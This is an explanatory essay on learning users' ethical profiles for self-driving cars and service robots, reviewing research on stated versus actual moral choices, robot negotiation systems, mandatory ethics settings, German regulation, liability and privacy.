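| What should a machine do for you? | 50 | A moral setting, or a scenario choice about a car |
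| What would you approve of afterwards? | Probably 50, but she hasn't tried it yet | Her reaction after a few weeks in the car |

Designers have asked all four questions, often without distinguishing them. Exosoul asked people whether they would stop to help at the post office, and Riehle's car is also meant to do what its driver would do. The Moral Machine asks what a car should do. Speeding is a matter of hard ethics, so a carmaker could settle it without asking anyone, but the four questions can have different answers when the issue is how much room to leave a cyclist.

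Even a small change in a question's wording can affect the answers. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), 240 people considered 24 dilemmas and answered either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…". How close they were to the potential victim influenced what they said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. A woman might think it wrong to save her brother ahead of two strangers and still expect to do it. If her car's profile came only from questions about what is acceptable, the car would give her family less priority than she would.

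### Real money and real pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, compared what people say they would do with what they do. They gave each of 20 participants £20 and a video link to another volunteer. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to that volunteer. A full pound cancelled the shock, and paying nothing meant the strongest one. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant who spent nothing might go home with £200. The participants had met the volunteer and felt a mild sample shock themselves. (The volunteer was working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings of earlier shocks.)

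Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and answered what they would do. On average they expected to keep £1.53, whereas the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything, but everyone in the real version did. The researchers asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less when the shocks were real.

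A follow-up weakens this apparently strong case against asking people anything. The researchers created three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. The first was a longer text, the second took people through all 20 rounds on a computer, and the third included the meeting and the sample shock, so people had to imagine only the money and the later shocks. People said they would keep more at each step, and in the last version the amount was statistically indistinguishable from what people kept in the real one. That group had only 15 members, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, much of the gap seems to come from asking too simple a question. The short description asked people whether they would spend the money or keep it, while the real participants made 20 decisions and could be a little selfish in each.

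A designer could learn from this without giving anyone a shock. The question "Would you wait behind a cyclist?" gives the driver little context. She might answer differently in a simulator, where she is stuck behind a slow cyclist and a clock shows she has six minutes to catch her train.

### Whether answers predict one person's conduct

The averages don't show how one person's answers relate to what that person does, which a machine with a single user needs to know. Suppose Ann says she would keep £1 and Ben says £3, and they then keep £11 and £13. Their answers were far too low, but a program could correct them by adding £10. If Ann instead keeps £13 and Ben £11, no such correction works, because the answers put them in the wrong order. FeldmanHall and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases, because different people did the real and imaginary versions.

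In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had students rate the options in ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that a very painful but nonlethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know that.

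In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 other students who only read about the cages, 66% said they would. The laboratory students' ratings of the imaginary dilemmas did not significantly predict who pressed the real button, though they did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and his co-authors concluded that responses to imaginary dilemmas predict little about behaviour.

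Several psychologists disputed this. Evans and Brandt noted that the ratings predicted answers about imaginary mice but not decisions about real ones, and that this alone doesn't prove the ratings were more strongly linked to the answers than to the decisions. When they compared the two links directly, they found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the point in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, and conceded that their study was far too small for that comparison.

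Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data. Because the students had rated the two options in each dilemma separately, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure which option each student preferred. This difference came close to being a statistically significant predictor of the real decisions (p = 0.077), and a Bayesian analysis favoured neither a link nor its absence. Bostyn and Roets object that the subtraction treats a student who approves of both options like one who disapproves of both. This objection matters for a theory of moral thinking but seems less serious for predicting a choice between two options, and the logistic choice model makes the same subtraction.

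The students may also not have believed the dilemma was real. Only 12 were certain that no shock would come, but on average they were 55% sure of it. Bostyn and his co-authors report that leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, remain doubtful, since many students have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which used fake shocks.

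Colman and his co-authors also describe their own experiment, in which participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. When the meals were real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants did so. When the meals were imaginary, 91% and 73% said they would. People were therefore less willing to sacrifice one child for five in reality than in imagination, the reverse of the result with mice facing pain. A carmaker that wanted to correct its customers' answers wouldn't know in advance which way to adjust them.

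Later studies found a weak link between what individuals say they would do and what they actually do. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, but Bostyn, who worked on the study, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

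Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found that answers to imaginary dilemmas can predict real choices years later. He invited back 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. This time the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses, and people who had once failed to pull the lever when it would have saved more lives were more likely to make the equivalent choice again. The stakes were tiny, and the person deciding could not lose his or her own bonus. Tests of traits such as Machiavellianism, which had predicted some of the imaginary choices, did not predict immoral choices about real money.

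These studies suggest that a person's answers are some guide to her conduct, but tell a machine much less than it would need to act for her. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* gives one reason. Each participant chose whether to shock one volunteer to spare two, watched the shocks, and then chose again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one participant told Bostyn. A machine that had stored "shock one to spare two" as this person's value would have hurt the same volunteer twice. A fleet of cars could make the same mistake by taking the same short cut past the same house every morning, even if each owner thought the noise should be shared.

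### Dilemmas at the wheel

Researchers can't run these experiments with real crashes, so they have turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) reports the Osnabrück experiment with the virtual suburb. An obstacle appeared ahead in each of two lanes, and the driver had to hit one. A model that gave each object, animal or person a single number for its value described the choices well. But each person made only nine choices per condition, so the researchers pooled everyone's data, and the numbers describe the group rather than any one driver.

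Some experiments have found large differences between what people do in virtual reality and what they favour in written surveys. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, several of them about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. In one pair of experiments, 70% and 63% of participants pushed him in virtual reality, while 20% and 10% favoured pushing him in a survey. These experiments compared an action in the headset with a judgement on paper, so participants may have been answering a different question as well as using a different medium.

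In *How does the method change what we measure* (2019), Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues asked the same question in different ways. In their first study, 85 people chose which of two obstacles to spare, 20 times in a realistic street scene and 20 times with words in place of the figures. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Across both studies, participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and old people about 10%. The choices barely changed with the method. The clearest exception was in the second study, where participants spared old people somewhat more often in the realistic scene, perhaps because the word "elderly" draws attention only to age, or because some participants couldn't tell how old the virtual figures were.

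This suggests that a cheap survey can replace an expensive headset for questions about traffic. It doesn't show that either predicts what a driver would do on a road, because the people wearing the headset knew that nobody would die. Both methods also produce a preference that a carmaker may have to ignore. An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry has rejected any use of age or sex in such decisions.

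### Time pressure and point of view

If conduct in an emergency reveals a person's values, it should reveal much the same values however long the person has to decide. The second study by Sütfeld and colleagues gave 93 people either about four seconds or less than two. With less time, age affected their choices less, and sex probably did too. Participants changed lanes about as often as they did with more time, so they didn't freeze. They may have pressed the wrong button, mistaken an old man for a young one, or run out of time to weigh the two. The 2017 study had also found that severe time pressure makes choices less consistent, which it presents as an argument for letting an algorithm decide.

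Besides removing mistakes, more time can change people's moral choices. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, asked people what a self-driving car should do when it must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. Some participants had to answer within five seconds, while others had up to 30. Of the hurried group, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of the group with more time. The difference appeared again in the next three studies, including one in which the car was heading for a barrier instead of the pedestrian, so hurried participants weren't simply choosing to swerve.

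Part of this difference may come from how the researchers cleaned the data. They removed about a quarter of the first sample, including people who had 30 seconds but answered in less than seven. This left only people who chose to take their time in the slow group, and they may differ from the others in more than speed. But in a smaller virtual-reality study that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, time pressure also made drivers more willing to sacrifice themselves.

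Frank and colleagues also varied the point of view, asking people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. The pedestrian died in 32.4% of decisions made from the passenger's point of view, 22.8% from the pedestrian's and 30.7% from the observer's. The effect is modest, and even people who imagined being the passenger mostly chose to sacrifice themselves. But a carmaker will nearly always question its users as passengers, and the same people would answer slightly differently as pedestrians.

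### Choosing in advance

People in a calm state underestimate how much a strong feeling will change what they want, an error psychologists call the hot–cold empathy gap. Colman and colleagues suggest that this could explain the results with the mice and with the £20. If a driver programs her car on a calm Sunday evening, the settings record her calm preferences, whereas a demonstration on Monday morning, when she is late, records what she wants under pressure.

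People may be calmer riding in an automated car than driving. In a study of 15 people that Pucci and Gagliardi include, participants were more agitated and felt more responsible when they drove through a dilemma than when a self-driving car did the driving. With so few people this is only a hint, but it fits the everyday experience that passengers mind a red light less than drivers do. If riding is calmer, the owner who speeds when she drives might not want her automated car to speed.

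Choices made in advance also have a weakness, because they are influenced by what other people choose. Pucci and Gagliardi summarise four experiments on self-driving cars by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, with 94, 276, 111 and 200 participants. People generally preferred the outcome with the least total harm, but less so as the risk to the driver rose. They became more willing to minimise total harm when other people did the same. This is reasonable, since few people want to be the only one making a sacrifice. But it means that a settings screen with the line "most drivers near you protect their passengers first" would change the answers it was supposed to collect.

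### The example of medical proxies

Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious, and doctors often ask a relative what she would have wanted. The relative has to work out what she would stand by if she could see her own situation, which is close to the fourth question in the table. He isn't supposed to answer with what he wants for her or extrapolate from her habits. If she smoked for 40 years and hated it, her smoking doesn't show that she would refuse treatment for her lungs.

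A machine with an ethical profile has much the same task as a relative deciding for an unconscious patient, and it can fail in similar ways. A relative who has never discussed the matter with the patient may fall back on his own wishes, just as a language model falls back on stereotypes when an interview contains nothing relevant. The machine has a large advantage, because it can usually consult its user. A car can't do so in the last second before a crash, but it can describe in advance what it plans to do on wet roads and ask its owner whether she agrees.

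### Copying conduct

The argument for copying what users do is that acting on a value means giving something up. A person loses nothing by saying she would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain, and FeldmanHall's participants show how unreliable such a promise may be. A driver who waits behind a cyclist loses time, so her patience is sincere. Her conduct also reflects considerations that neither she nor the designer would think to mention.

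But a habit can be sincere without being something she wants to pass on. The driver speeds because she gets up too late, the road is wide and the car behind her is close. None of these is a value, and some of them don't apply to the car, which never oversleeps and doesn't mind being tailgated. An imitation would preserve the result of her weakness after the cause had gone. (It may also get her motives wrong, since many motives fit the same behaviour.)

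For some drivers, ten years of speeding surely do reveal their true priorities, and their disapproval of speeding is just talk. To find out whether this is true of a particular driver, one could offer her a car with a limiter that keeps to the speed limit without any effort from her. If she switches the limiter off within a week, her disapproval was mostly talk. If she leaves it on and accepts arriving six minutes later every day, her conduct supports her stated value.

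### Following answers

A driver answering questions can consider more than she can in a single moment of driving. She can think about the child she hasn't met yet, compare several cases and notice that she is treating them differently. Bostyn and Roets also agree with Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) that answers to imaginary dilemmas are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour, because they help to explain how people judge each other's character. An owner may care more about being able to defend her car's behaviour to the neighbours than about whether it does what she would have done in a panic.

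"Considered" can describe very different amounts of thought. A customer who clicks through 20 scenarios in a showroom has nothing at stake and may never think about them again. Her answers can depend on the time she had, the role she imagined and the length of the description. She may reverse her answers to hard questions a few days later. Even judgements about what someone should do can depend on the circumstances. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), Gold, Pulford and Colman ran a quiz in which players could lose their winnings, and people who were present judged the dilemma differently from people who read about it.

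Answers also tend to be too general. The driver who says "Keep to the limit" would make an exception if her son had an asthma attack in the back seat. She would have said so if anyone had asked, but her answer to the general question doesn't include the exception.

### Following endorsed values

The third position treats both conduct and answers as evidence of the values a person stands by after considering both, since people can be wrong in either. The driver acts wrongly by her own standards when she speeds. She may also say she wants two metres between her car and every cyclist, then find after a month of waiting behind them that one and a half would have satisfied her. Asking what she endorses lets her correct either mistake, so no outsider has to decide whether her conduct or her answers show her real values.

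Copying what users endorse is probably the right aim for a machine that serves one person, but nobody can observe endorsement directly. The machine only gets another answer, given later and under different conditions, and that answer can also be biased. After a year in a car that crawls past schools, for example, a driver may approve of crawling because she is used to it. She might have come to approve of faster driving if the car had done that instead. Approval is weak evidence that a machine is behaving well if the machine helped to form that approval.

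A user's approval after the event also depends on luck. She may be glad the car kept to the speed limit when a child runs into the road but resent it when she misses a flight, though the car behaved identically. The outcome influenced the philosophers who rated drivers at a yellow light in the same way. And someone has to decide how much reflection is enough. A designer who keeps asking "are you sure?" until the user agrees with him has recorded his own ethics in her profile as if they were hers.

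These objections are no reason to prefer conduct or quick answers, which have the same faults and give the user less chance to correct them. But they do mean the designer should set the conditions for reflection before he knows what she will conclude. The experiments suggest some possible conditions. The question should describe a real episode in detail, including what she lost by it. She should have plenty of time, consider the episode from the pedestrian's point of view as well as the driver's, and answer before she sees what other drivers chose. If possible, she should also decide without knowing how things turned out.

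### When the sources disagree

A program that simply pools everything it knows about a user will not follow her endorsed values, even if she has stated them clearly. Suppose the driver says that a car should leave cyclists two metres, and the record of 750 passes shows that she leaves 1.2 metres on average. If the program weights the two by their precision, and her one answer is about as precise as one recorded pass, the combined estimate is

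(1 × 2.0 + 750 × 1.2) / 751 ≈ 1.201 metres

Her answer moves the result by about a millimetre. The formula is correct when the two sources are noisy measurements of the same thing, but here one measures what she does and the other what she believes is right. Her conduct dominates the result only because there is more data on it. Averaging the two with equal weight would give 1.6 metres, which she neither practises nor believes in.

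The program should therefore store each piece of evidence with the question it answers, and look for a reason for the gap before combining anything. The reason may be a factual mistake. Many people judge distances badly from a moving car, and she may think she already leaves two metres. In that case, her conduct matches her values as far as she knows, and the car only has to show her the measurement.

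The gap may also depend on circumstances. Suppose she leaves 1.8 metres when she is on time and one metre when she is late, and she is late three days in four. Her average is then 0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.2 metres, but her conduct nearly matches her answer when she isn't rushed. Since lateness explains the other days, the program can leave out its effect and set the car to about 1.8 metres.

Leaving out her hurry is a moral decision, because it treats the hurry as interference rather than as part of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this decision can't be made from data alone, however much there is. The driver can make it if the car asks her: "You leave less room when you are late. Should I?" She might say no, or she might say that a little less room is fine when she is late for work. She would then have to say how much less, which is a better question than the one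 she answered in the showroom.

If both sources stay firm and she hasn't yet answered, the car could reasonably give the next cyclist the larger distance, because wrongly choosing it only delays her by a few seconds, while wrongly choosing the smaller one puts someone else at risk. Her eventual answer may depend on the situation. She might want the car to keep to the speed limit every morning, leave two metres for children on bicycles and a metre and a half for everyone else, and ignore the speed limit when she is taking her son to the hospital. The designer may have to refuse the last request, but he now knows what she wants and why.

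## Limits on acting from a learned profile

A machine that acts on a learned profile should first discard every option that the law or a safety rule forbids, and then use the profile to rank the rest. For example, if the law requires a self-driving car to leave at least a metre and a half when passing a cyclist, the car would use its owner's value weights only to choose between passing at that distance, passing wider and waiting.

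If the machine treats the law as one more consideration with a very large weight, a strong enough preference could outweigh it. For example, if an illegal pass carries a penalty of 50 points and each second of delay a penalty of 0.3, the car will break the law to avoid any wait longer than about 167 seconds. If the law instead acts as a filter that removes illegal options, the car will not make the pass however long the delay. Exceptions, such as a drive to the hospital, then have to be part of the rule, where lawmakers can examine them.

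The filter doesn't help when two users want incompatible things and both requests are lawful.

### Robots that negotiate

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such conflicts that builds on the Exosoul project. In its main example, two robots, each pushing a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, reach a lift that holds only one robot and its passenger. One passenger, Alice, has an injured leg, and the other, Bob, is elderly and has a flight that is about to board.

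Each user's profile grades how important it is to let various kinds of people go first, with separate grades for different places. At the airport, Alice gives 2 to elderly people, 3 to injured people and 5 to people in an emergency. The robots take turns to make offers. An offer names the disputed task, here taking the lift, and discloses one or more facts about the sender's user. The first offer contains one fact, and each later offer adds another. The robot that receives an offer scores it with its own user's grades:

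utility = (grades for the facts in the offer) − (grades for all the facts about its own user)

If the result is above zero, the robot accepts and its user waits. Otherwise it rejects the offer and makes one of its own:

1. Bob's robot discloses that he is elderly. Alice's robot calculates 2 − 3 = −1 and rejects the offer.
2. Alice's robot discloses her injury. Bob's robot scores this with Bob's grades and also rejects it.
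3. Bob's robot adds that his flight is boarding. Alice's robot calculates 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 and accepts, so Bob takes the lift first.

(Memon and colleagues' own calculation uses a 4 for Alice's injury where their list of her grades has a 3, but the outcome is the same.)

A robot that has disclosed everything sends an empty offer so the other robot can finish. When both have no more facts to disclose, they stop without an agreement and apply a fixed rule, such as first come, first served. Alice's robot never receives Bob's grades and gives way because Alice's own values favour an old man who may miss his flight.

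The researchers tested the system on two small wheeled robots with ten invented users. Each of the 45 pairs of users negotiated four times in an airport and four times in a hospital, for a total of 180 negotiations in each setting. The robots reached agreement in 77.8% of the negotiations in the airport and 73.3% in the hospital, and took 0.67 seconds on average. Sixteen pairs had a different result in the hospital than in the airport.

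Every outcome matched the one Memon and colleagues had worked out by hand, which shows that the robots do the calculation correctly. But the expected outcomes came from the same invented profiles the robots used, so the match doesn't show that real passengers would accept the results. They plan to test that with people.

Changing one grade by a single point can change what the robot does. The test versions of Alice and Bob had longer profiles, and in the hospital Bob's robot let Alice go first. Matching each fact about them to the most similar grade in Bob's profile gives her 14 points and him 13. Alice is pregnant, and if Bob had given pregnant people a 2 instead of a 3, the scores would have tied and his robot would not have given way. People's answers often shift by one point from one day to the next. Because the grades are added together, several small troubles can outweigh one serious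 one.

The system also rewards ungenerous profiles, which is a bigger problem. A user who gives 5 to his own condition and 0 to everyone else's will never have to give way. He wins whenever the other user is generous, and the worst case for him is first come, first served. Generous users wait more often and get nothing for it later. If many people learned this, the profiles would soon stop describing anyone's ethics.

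### One robot, two users

A robot helping one person may also have to decide whether to leave her to help someone else. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) let a single robot negotiate on behalf of both people. In their example, the robot is guiding Alice through a shopping centre. She has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask for help finding the pharmacy.

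The robot first scores Bob's offer using Alice's values. She gives 2 to elderly people, 4 to people with a small child and 3 to people in a hurry, so the result is 2 − (4 + 3) = −5. The robot then discloses that there is a small child and switches to Bob's values. He gives 5 to people with a small child and 4 to elderly people, so the result is 5 − 4 = 1. By Bob's values, the robot should carry on to the bathroom.

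The researchers simulated this with ten fictional users and got the expected result in all 90 cases, usually within about 1.6 seconds. As with the two robots, this tested the program, not whether people like its decisions. An emergency can override the negotiation at any time. The robot relies on users to tell the truth about most conditions, but it can verify some of them, for example by scanning a boarding pass. Reichert and colleagues leave open what the robot should do if several people interrupt at once and agree on who should go next, but the person it is serving disagrees.

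Both systems assume that everyone affected has a profile and a robot to negotiate for them. A pedestrian in front of a car has neither, so if the car follows only its owner's profile, the pedestrian's safety depends on what the owner thinks of pedestrians.

### Cars that people want others to buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied this conflict in six surveys with 1,928 Americans. Contissa and colleagues described some of these surveys in connection with the ethical knob. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the 2016 paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan with notes. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the car could save only one pedestrian, approval fell to 23%.

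In another survey, participants divided 100 points among ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy. The gap grew when participants imagined a relative riding with them. They rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that would protect them.

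Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, in which everyone benefits if others make a sacrifice and is tempted not to make it. Governments often deal with such dilemmas by passing a law, but the participants disliked that idea as well. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government left the matter alone and 21 if it required cars to minimise deaths. The researchers therefore warn that such a law could cost more lives than it saved by delaying the switch to safer cars. (They add that public opinion on so new a subject may change.)

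A personal profile also leaves out a distinction found in these answers, between a user's view of how her own car should treat other people and her view of how their cars should treat her. Her car can act only on the first view. To get what she wants from other people's cars, she needs a rule that binds everyone or the voluntary cooperation of other drivers.

### The case for a mandatory setting

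Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that the state should require the same ethics setting in every car, one that would minimise harm to everyone affected. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises their reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on the argument, gives an example with three people in two cars. One way to reproduce its figures is to assume that two people are in one car, one is in the other, and everyone in one of the cars must die. Each person is equally likely to be travelling alone, and each car is equally likely to make the choice. If both cars minimise deaths, only the lone traveller dies. If both protect their own passengers, everyone in the car that doesn't choose dies, so one or two deaths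 are equally likely and the average is 1.5.

The same assumptions give the risk for one of the three, Johanna, when she chooses a setting for whichever car she is in alone. (In the car with two people, both settings save the passengers.)

| Johanna's chance of dying | The others minimise deaths | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Johanna minimises deaths** | 33% | 67% |
| **Johanna protects herself** | 17% | 50% |

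The 17%, for example, is the chance that she is alone (one in three) multiplied by the chance that the other car chooses (one in two). Protecting herself makes her safer by 17 percentage points whatever the others do. The others have the same reason to protect themselves, so all three end up with a 50% risk. A mandatory setting would lower each person's risk to 33%.

The argument is sound for people who take turns in the different positions, but many don't. Someone who always travels with a companion would never die under the mandatory setting. Someone who always drives alone would die every time under it, and only half the time if everyone were selfish, so the solo driver has no selfish reason to agree to it. Pedestrians don't fit the game either, because they have no setting to choose and so nothing to offer in exchange for the drivers' restraint. They still have a strong claim to protection,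 but it can't rest on a bargain between car owners.

The game also leaves out how rare such choices are. Suppose human drivers in some region would kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars would kill 100. If six of those 100 deaths came from choices between lives under selfish settings, the ratio of 1.5 to 1 implies that a mandatory setting would reduce them to four, saving two lives a year. If the mandate delayed the changeover to self-driving cars by one day, about 2.5 more people would die.

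### The case for individual choice

People disagree deeply about these cases, and Pan also presents the argument that individuals should choose because neither governments nor carmakers have the moral authority to settle them. The German transport ministry's ethics commission had a similar concern. Its report, which the German government sent to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2017), describes a car on a mountain road that suddenly detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or to hit the children. If a programmer decides in advance, even correctly, someone else has decided whether the driver dies. The commission saw a danger of strong paternalism if the state prescribed that decision.

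This is a good argument for letting people sacrifice themselves, but a much weaker one for letting them sacrifice others. The law could forbid any setting that favours the passenger over people outside, but let an adult travelling alone accept more risk than the rule requires. That would prevent the shift towards selfish settings shown in the table and still leave passengers some freedom to follow their conscience.

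Bracanović would allow neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings in cars. He expects most owners to choose a selfish personal setting, citing a poll in which 64% said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. He argues that such a setting treats other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival. He objects that a mandatory setting also uses some people merely as a means to save others, and that it takes a moral decision away from the people involved. He compares it to a lottery in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person and use the organs to save several patients. People would live in fear of such a lottery even if it saved lives. He therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing one human life over another.

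A car that tries to avoid every collision, without comparing the people in front of it, would still have to brake and steer somehow, and an engineer could often predict who would be hit. But it would still be meaningfully different from a car that makes the comparison. Leaving the comparison out would remove very little from a learned profile, because one driver's record contains almost no evidence about such crashes.

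### What German rules allow

The ninth of the commission's 20 rules, on unavoidable accidents, forbids classifying people by personal characteristics such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. This last requirement would rule out the egoistic position on the ethical knob, at least when it would sacrifice a bystander on the pavement.

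The commission did not fully agree on whether a car may count lives. It thought that a program to minimise casualties could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Even those who died would then have had reason to want the program beforehand, much as people have reason to want a vaccine that very rarely harms someone. One problem for this argument is that counting lives raises the risk to a person who always drives alone. The members did agree that a car may not kill an uninvolved person to save several others, and they asked for more research on cases where everyone is already in danger.

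Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, passed in the summer of 2021, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the act forbids the system from weighing them by personal characteristics. It leaves much open, including whether the system may consider how many people are in danger. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, credits Germany with leading the world in regulating such cars, but describes the act's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

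The ban on using personal characteristics is hard to apply to a learned profile. Participants in the virtual-reality experiments spared children far more often than old people, so a model trained on such choices will learn to use age. Deleting the entry for age may not be enough, since a program that works from camera images can use height or a walking frame instead. An engineer could test for this by running a simulated crash, then running it again with a child and an adult in each other's places. If the car changes course, its choice still depends on age.

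The ban applies to unavoidable crashes, so a car may still slow down near a playground. The commission wants cars to drive defensively and take special care of vulnerable road users. It would permit cars to learn while in use only if they meet the safety requirements and the learning doesn't undermine the other rules. A car that updated its owner's profile every night would therefore need checking after each update.

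### Who answers for an act nobody chose

Suppose a car has learned from its owner to pass cyclists closely, and it injures someone. Bonnefon and his co-authors ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one of several moral algorithms is to blame for the harm it causes. This owner did less than that buyer, because she never chose a setting for how closely to pass and has never looked at her profile.

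It seems wrong to blame her as if she had been driving. If she had been, she could have noticed that the cyclist was wobbling. She also didn't know which of her habits the car had copied, or how it would apply them on a road she had never used. But she bears some of the blame if the car had shown her a clear description of how it passes cyclists and she had approved it, and more if she had refused a suggestion to leave more room. Her responsibility depends on what she knew and could have changed, and recording her habits doesn't tell her what the car will do or let her change it.

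The manufacturer's engineers decided what to record, how much weight to give to simulated emergencies and how far a profile could depart from the default. The German commission holds that responsibility moves from drivers to the makers and operators of automated systems, and to the authorities that regulate them. It also expects makers to keep monitoring and improving the cars they have sold. If a company saw many of its profiles drifting towards close passes, it would have a weak defence in saying that its customers drive that way.

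Deserving blame is also different from owing compensation. An owner or her insurer might have to pay for an injury that was nobody's fault, and a court could order this without claiming that the car had carried out her will.

A driver's excuse doesn't extend to a car that acts on her learned profile. The commission points out that courts excuse a driver who acted out of necessity by looking back at the particular circumstances. The car copies her panicked reaction without panicking itself, and designers who turn that reaction into a standing policy need to justify the policy.

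To sort this out, investigators would have to know which version of the profile the car was using, what the owner had seen of it and which safety limits applied. The commission already recommends recording whether the person or the machine was in control. If the profile keeps changing, that record would also have to include a copy of the profile in use at the time.

### The privacy of a profile

A profile detailed enough for a machine to act on someone's behalf could also be used to embarrass or exploit her. An insurer might want to know how she weighs her time against a cyclist's safety, and a political campaign might want to know how much she cares about loyalty or authority.

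The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing health data, or personal data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as the person's explicit consent applies. This rule fairly clearly covers a file that describes the user as a Kantian or a believer in divine command. It probably doesn't cover a preference for staying two metres from cyclists, at least on its own. A long list of value weights is a less clear case, but a careful company would treat it as protected because a reader could often infer the user's beliefs from it.

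Consent means little if a customer can't use the car without giving it. The German commission says that owners and users should decide what happens to their vehicle data, and that sharing counts as voluntary only if they have serious alternatives. Applied to a learned profile, this would mean selling the car with a decent default setting that records nothing about its owner's values.

RobEthiChor protects the profile by never sending it to the other robot. Each robot scores offers locally, deletes them afterwards and discloses only conditions that its user has agreed to share. Some private information still gets out, because these conditions can include pregnancy, injury or anxiety. The robot's answers also reveal part of the profile. If it rejects "elderly" but accepts "elderly and about to miss a flight", it shows roughly how its user values the two conditions. Someone who negotiated with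 it many times, making up a different user each time, could reconstruct most of the grades.

Reichert's single robot has to hold both users' full data at once, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers. It keeps the two sets separate and deletes the interrupting user's data after the negotiation, unless it will now serve that user. But if Bob later complains that the robot abandoned him, nobody will be able to check why, because the records will be gone. As a compromise, the robot could give each user a copy of the decision and the facts about that user that went into it, and keep nothing itself.

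Building the profile can also violate the user's values. A robot that watches a woman at home to learn how much she values her privacy may violate that privacy before it finds out. Misselhorn prefers guided scenarios to silent observation partly for this reason.

### The moral avatar

The risks discussed so far fall mostly on people other than the user. In home care the user herself is most at risk, and the argument for following her profile is strongest there. Misselhorn calls a care robot that follows its user's profile a "moral avatar", a representation or extension of the user's moral character.

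Misselhorn starts from the fact that frail people who need help can lose control of their lives to those who provide it. Relatives and carers may press their own views about risk, privacy or a healthy diet. A robot that has learned a frail person's values has no views of its own to press, so it may respect that person's autonomy better than relatives and carers do, and may help the person stay at home for longer. Misselhorn restricts the argument to people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives.

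To the objection that a person who hands moral decisions to a machine gives up part of her autonomy, Misselhorn replies that the robot acts only when the user can't decide for herself. A remote-controlled robot would leave every decision to the user, but it couldn't remind her of a tablet she was about to forget. The user also has to think about her values to train the learning robot. Other writers argue that care is about dependence and vulnerability, and that old people who insist on their independence misunderstand it. Misselhorn finds this patronising, and she is surely right that a person's wish to decide for herself matters no less when she becomes frail.

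The argument for treating a robot as an extension of its user's moral character is weaker when the user has harmful values. A man might train his robot to insult the cleaner or to refuse entry to nurses of a certain origin. Misselhorn says that a care system should ignore a user's preference for offending or injuring others, and the filter for law and safety can remove the worst cases. These limits rightly keep the robot from being a full extension of his moral character.

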